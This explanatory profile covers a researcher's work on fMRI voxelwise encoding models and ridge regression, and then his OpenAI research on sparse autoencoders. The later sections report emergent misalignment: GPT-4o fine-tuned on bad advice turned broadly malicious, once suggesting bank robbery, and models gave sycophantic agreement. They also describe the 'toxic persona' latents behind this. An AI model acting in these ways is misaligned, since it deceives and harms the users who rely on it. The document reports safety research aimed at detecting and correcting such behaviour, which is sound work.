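Ordinary ridge regression is fast on fMRI data because most of the computation is the same for every voxel. The weights are b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, so the software can compute everything before y once and reuse it for all 80,000 voxels. When there are more features than time points, it can also work with a table that compares every time point with every other. For the two feature spaces above, this means inverting a matrix with 3,600 rows instead of 33,040. Another shortcut lets the software try many values of λ with little extra computation, but only when all features have the same penalty.

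The 2022 paper offers two ways around this. The first, random search, splits the penalties into an overall strength and a set of relative weights that add up to one. Penalties of 0.1 and 100, for example, correspond to relative weights of 0.999 and 0.001. The software draws the relative weights at random and rescales the feature spaces accordingly, which turns the problem back into ordinary ridge regression. It can then use the shortcuts to test many strengths on all voxels at once, keeping the best combination for each voxel. The second, gradient descent, improves each voxel's penalties step by step. It works better with many feature spaces, but the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of voxels.

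The researchers compared the methods on three datasets:

| Dataset | What the person did | Time points for fitting | Time points for testing | Feature spaces | Voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips | Watched silent clips | 3,600 | 270 | 2 | 73,221 |
| Stories | Listened with eyes closed | 3,737 | 291 | 4 | 73,165 |
| Short films | Watched films with sound | 3,572 | 807 | 22 | 85,483 |

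Both methods were several orders of magnitude faster than the laboratory's 2019 software, which used a third kind of search. Part of the speedup came from running on a graphics processor (GPU), but random search was also faster on an ordinary processor. Random search beat gradient descent on all three datasets, even with 22 feature spaces. But it improves slowly after the first few draws, and its results depend partly on how the software draws the weights, so the researchers recommend starting with random search and then refining the best-predicted voxels with gradient descent.

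### himalaya and the tutorials

The Python package himalaya contains all these methods. It runs on CPUs or GPUs, and its models work like those in scikit-learn, so users can combine the two libraries. The 2022 paper credits Dupré la Tour and Michael Eickenberg with the software. Researchers have also used it to study other senses. *Vicarious body maps bridge vision and touch in the human brain* used himalaya to fit one feature space for vision and another for touch.

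Dupré la Tour also helped write a course on the whole approach, and the laboratory presented the course at a conference in 2021. It has nine notebooks, three of them optional, and uses public recordings of five people watching the short clips. It covers describing the film, fitting the model, testing it and interpreting the result, but not designing an experiment or running a scanner. One optional notebook, Gallant Lab's *Understand ridge regression and hyperparameter selection*, uses invented data to show how ordinary regression becomes unstable when two features are almost identical. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) is a guide to the approach, published after Dupré la Tour moved to OpenAI.

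The last notebook fits motion energy and WordNet together. In the joint model, WordNet helps predict activity only in areas that respond to categories such as faces and bodies, and no longer in the early visual areas. Fitting takes about six minutes on a GPU and can take more than an hour on an ordinary processor, according to the notebook. To save time, it includes only the 6,849 voxels with a repeatable response, with a warning not to do this in a real analysis.

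### An alternative without cross-validation

In *Exploring an EM-algorithm for banded regression in computational neuroscience*, Fuglsang, Madsen and colleagues (2024) proposed another way to set the penalties. Their model assumes that the weights in each group come from a normal distribution centred on zero, where a small variance acts like a large penalty. An expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates the weights given the variances, updates the variances to suit the weights, and repeats until both stop changing. The method needs no held-out runs to choose the penalties, and it can favour weights that change smoothly from one delay to the next.

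The researchers tested it on fMRI recordings of five people listening to music. They added 400 noise features to 42 real ones describing the music's genre and sound. Among the 10,000 best voxels, the average correlation between prediction and recording was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than with ordinary ridge regression, depending on the person. Ordinary ridge regression also made the noise features seem important in the auditory cortex, probably because cross-validation led to weaker penalties where the signal was stronger.

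Fuglsang and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with himalaya, so their study does not show which predicts better. With few data and a weak signal, their algorithm sometimes removed features that affected the simulated response. It can also be slow with many features and voxels, a case for which they describe the Berkeley algorithms as well optimised. Their faster version makes all voxels share the same penalties, so it loses the voxel-by-voxel selection that Dupré la Tour studied.

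### What a good prediction means

If a feature space predicts a voxel's activity, that activity carries some information related to those features, but the region doesn't necessarily compute them. Fuglsang and colleagues simulated a response that depended only on the sound of speech, then fitted a model with only phonemes as features. The model learned a plausible response to phonemes, although they had no effect of their own. Banded ridge regression can select between sound and phonemes when both are in the model, but it can't correct for a feature the researcher left out.

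Interpreting the weights requires similar caution. The tutorials use them to map which objects and actions each voxel responds to most. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) warn that such interpretations can be problematic when features are correlated and the model uses penalties. Both conditions hold in most experiments with films and stories. A feature may matter to the brain and still have a small weight because an overlapping feature received most of the weight.

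### Other studies from Berkeley

Dupré la Tour also co-authored studies of language. In *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening*, Catherine Chen, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used banded ridge regression to combine ten feature spaces. Eight described the language at different timescales, and the other two described the sound and the moving image, so that brain responses to these would not be attributed to language. They concluded that the brain organises language timescales similarly during reading and listening. Neurotree's list of his publications also includes a 2023 paper, led by Fatma Deniz, on how context affects the brain's representation of meaning.

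A more recent preprint by Matteo Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant studies differences between people. According to *Open reviews (2025)*, the researchers fitted encoding models to people listening to about two hours of stories and used the regression weights as a "fingerprint" of each person's brain. Gallant Lab's *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (2025) reports robust differences in how people represent concepts and links them to each person's cognitive traits.

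## What has he done on interpretability at OpenAI?

Dupré la Tour's published work at OpenAI is about sparse autoencoders. He first worked on how to train them on very large models, then used them to study why a model misbehaves. A single unit inside a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so examining the units one by one explains little. Researchers hope that each unit of a sparse autoencoder, called a latent, will correspond to one recognisable concept.

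### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described how to train an autoencoder on these numbers. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. If x is the list for one token, the encoder and decoder are:

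z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b is an offset learned from the data. The encoder scores each latent by comparing x with a direction for that latent. The TopK rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's decoder direction by its score, then adds up the results and b. Suppose k is 2 and four latents score 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.7, so the reconstruction is 0.9 times the first decoder direction plus 0.7 times the third, plus b. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

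The decoder's directions are like the patterns in sparse coding. But sparse coding requires solving a lasso problem for every new input, while the encoder computes the scores in a single step, which makes the method practical for billions of tokens.

Many earlier autoencoders limited the number of active latents with an absolute-value penalty, λΣ|z|, and researchers had to try different values of λ to get the number they wanted. TopK, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed for autoencoders in 2013, sets the number directly.

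### The GPT-4 run

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. The activations came from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model.

At this size, many latents stop activating altogether. In the researchers' tests, up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. To reduce this, they initialized each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. They also trained dead latents to help reconstruct whatever the active ones had missed, so that the dead ones kept learning. In the GPT-4 run, only 7% of latents were dead.

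To judge the result, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, but that measure compares it with setting all the activations to zero, which damages the predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

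The researchers also fitted a formula for how the error depends on the total number of latents and the number active. According to the formula, with 32 active latents, increasing the total from 131,072 to 16.8 million would reduce the error from about 42% to 30% of what it would be if one always predicted the average activations. About 20% would remain however many latents one added. They do not fully understand why, but suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise.

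### His part in the paper

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Leo Gao wrote the training code and ran most of the scaling experiments, and Gabriel Goh suggested using TopK. Dupré la Tour helped refine the scaling laws, including the formula above, and analysed different layers of GPT-2 small, a much smaller model. He also studied what TopK changes compared with the older penalty.

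The penalty makes latents weaker than they should be, just as the lasso shrinks weights. Researchers call this activation shrinkage. Suppose the best value for a latent is a, and training instead minimises

(a − z)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when z = a − λ/2. If a is 1 and λ is 0.4, the latent gets a value of 0.8. TopK has no penalty that would shrink the latents it keeps.

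Dupré la Tour tested this by keeping the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed, then searching for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In autoencoders trained with the penalty, the values tended to rise, as expected if they had been too small. In TopK autoencoders, they did not rise on average. Correcting the values removed only part of TopK's advantage, so shrinkage does not fully explain it.

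He also trained two other recent alternatives for comparison. Gated autoencoders determine which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate, and ProLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. With 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed activations better than ProLU and about as well as Gated. With 131,072 latents, TopK preserved the model's text predictions better than either.

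He also tested whether users could change the number of active latents after training, keeping a few for a simple description or more for an accurate one. He found that TopK autoencoders allow this only up to about the k used in training. A few extra latents reduce the error slightly, but many more make it much worse. Training discards everything below the top k, so it does little to make the lower-ranked values useful.

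Multi-TopK reduces this problem by training for two numbers at once:

L(k) + L(4k)/8

where L(k) is the reconstruction error with k active latents. If k is 32, the autoencoder must reconstruct well with 32 latents and, with an eighth of the weight, with 128. It then works over the whole range, though slightly less well at exactly 32. Users can also replace the fixed number with a threshold, so that some tokens use more latents than others. The paper lists TopK's fixed number per token as one of its limitations.

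His last contribution, which developed an idea and code from his colleague Carroll Wainwright, was finding that GPT-2's latents fall into two groups. About a quarter of the latents mostly use one quarter of the activation dimensions, and the rest mostly use the other three quarters. Latents in the smaller group respond to fewer than 100 different tokens each, while some in the larger group respond to as many as 1,000. The boundary between the groups is fuzzy, and the paper does not establish what the model uses the division for.

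### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Dupré la Tour is the second of nine authors and one of six core contributors. The paper came out in June 2025 and appeared at ICLR 2026.

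The researchers used a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 open-ended prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations. If adding the direction makes a normal model misbehave and subtracting it makes a misbehaving model behave, the latent probably helps cause the misbehavior.

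This left ten latents. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several others relate to sarcasm. Among the models trained on code or advice, the rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other bad habits. In support of this, they activated the toxic persona in the original model, which then predicted the bad advice better in every dataset and almost all the good advice worse.

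The latent may also give early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score, the share of answers that another model judged malicious or unethical, was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code reversed the effect, bringing its score down to 0.1%.

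Steering worked less consistently. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting the persona direction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Strong steering can also make answers incoherent, so the researchers limited its strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

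### Finding the latents behind a particular answer

The method in the persona paper has two drawbacks. It needs a normal model to compare with the bad one, and the latents that change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post from 1 December 2025, Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead estimated how much each latent contributed to an answer.

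They began by asking how much less likely an answer would become if a latent's direction were reset to its average level. Testing this directly would mean running the model again for each of about 2 million latents. They used a first-order approximation instead:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a the activations at one token of the prompt, and ā the average activations over many prompts. The gradient g is how fast the model's loss on the answer changes with the activations, and a lower loss means a more likely answer. Suppose g · d is −0.2, and the activations measure 3 along d, compared with an average of 1. Then δ = −0.2 × (1 − 3) = 0.4, so resetting the activations along d to their average would raise the loss by about 0.4. The same g works for every latent, so it only has to be computed once.

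A latent scores highly only if it is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. The approximation assumes the gradient stays roughly constant between a and ā, which may not hold for large changes.

To isolate the bad behaviour, the researchers compared good and bad answers to the same prompt and averaged the difference in δ over many pairs. They tried this on two models:

| Model's behaviour | Answer pairs | Effect of steering with the top latent |
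|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment after training on bad health information | 35 | 53% increase in misalignment |
| Inappropriate agreement with a user's beliefs | 148 | 40% increase in inappropriate agreement |

In both cases, more of the top 100 latents could steer the behaviour, and the average effect was larger, than when the researchers chose latents by change in activation. They checked this by steering the model and grading its new answers, rather than relying on the approximation alone.

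The same latent ranked highest in both cases. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme language, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. The overlap surprised them because flattering a user and threatening humanity seem to have little in common. Two cases are not enough to tell how many other kinds of bad behaviour involve this latent.

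### The assistant persona

Dupré la Tour also examined the latents that became less active after training on bad advice. He wrote up the results alone in a December 2025 OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. He used the same GPT-4o autoencoder as in the persona paper and tested whether reactivating any of the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most would correct the misaligned models' behavior.

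Steering with the latent that had fallen most worked best. It brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, while every other latent that improved behaviour made the answers less coherent. He called this one the "assistant persona" latent. It is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply, and on web pages that give practical explanations in a tone he likened to ChatGPT's. When he subtracted its direction, the answers became whimsical and abstract.

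Many of the other effective latents relate to answering questions or giving advice. Subtracting them from the original model often did little to make it misaligned, whereas steering with the toxic persona latent could both misalign the original model and realign a misaligned one. Dupré la Tour therefore describes the toxic persona and similar latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protection against it. This suggests two ways to repair a model, by suppressing the bad persona or restoring the helpful one. He speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing its default one, but has not tested this on harmless personas.

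A misalignment score below 1% means that the steered models almost never gave malicious answers to the test questions. The score does not measure accuracy, so a model trained on false health information may still have given incorrect information after steering.

### Similar features in open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for persona features in smaller models. In May 2025, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, including Andy Arditi, trained sparse autoencoders on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports latents for villains, cruelty and sarcasm that became stronger after training on bad medical advice. Removing ten of them from a single layer reduced misalignment significantly in each model, though not to zero. Many of these latents also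 strengthened, though less, after training on good medical advice, so a stronger latent is not enough to identify a misaligned model.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also found a persona direction in Qwen models. Removing it from one misaligned model roughly halved that model's 21% misalignment rate. Adding it to another model that shared only the original training produced 2.83% misaligned answers, versus about 1.1% for a random direction. The direction therefore has a causal effect in these models too, but the effect is small when the direction is transplanted.

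### How useful are sparse autoencoders?

The main criticism of sparse autoencoders is that they lose information, and that better reconstruction has not made them clearly better than simpler tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested them on detecting harmful requests, including some disguised with unfamiliar tricks. They report that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was almost perfect. A classifier using about 20 of the autoencoder's latents did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Even a linear probe did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

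*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could also match autoencoders at spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data. The DeepMind team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025. That December, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* explained that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to practical tasks with measurable results. The team regretted judging autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

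This criticism applies to part of the 2024 OpenAI paper, which compared methods largely by reconstruction error. But Gao and colleagues also wrote that reconstruction was not the final goal, and tested whether latents matched known concepts and had simple explanations. They acknowledged that many GPT-4 latents still responded to a mixture of things.

The steering results are less vulnerable to reconstruction error. Steering adds one direction to the model's full activations, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in the model. The search can still miss a relevant concept because of this error, but the error does not weaken the evidence from steering that a direction changes behaviour.

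The researchers may not have needed an autoencoder to find that direction. Soligo and colleagues, whose work the persona paper discusses, subtracted the average activations for good answers from those for bad ones and got a direction that controls misalignment in a smaller model. This simpler method may be enough for steering, but an autoencoder also splits the change into separate latents, which researchers can interpret by looking at the text that activates them. Wang and colleagues arrived at the idea of personas this way, and they report making faster progress with autoencoders than with simpler methods.

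They also acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, another model could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Finding an unknown problem after months of varied training would be a much stronger test. Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating mysterious failures, which is close to how Dupré la Tour has used them.

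### His stated views

Dupré la Tour's public statements are almost all technical. MATS describes his work as interpretability "for AI safety", and his mentor profile there lists monitoring, control, and scheming and deception among his areas of focus. He and his co-authors on the persona paper called the results a "positive update" on the usefulness of methods like sparse autoencoders and proposed using them in an early warning system for misalignment.

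He has no known public statements on how dangerous advanced AI may be or how governments should regulate it. He also has no known talks or new papers from 2026, apart from the conference publication of the persona paper.
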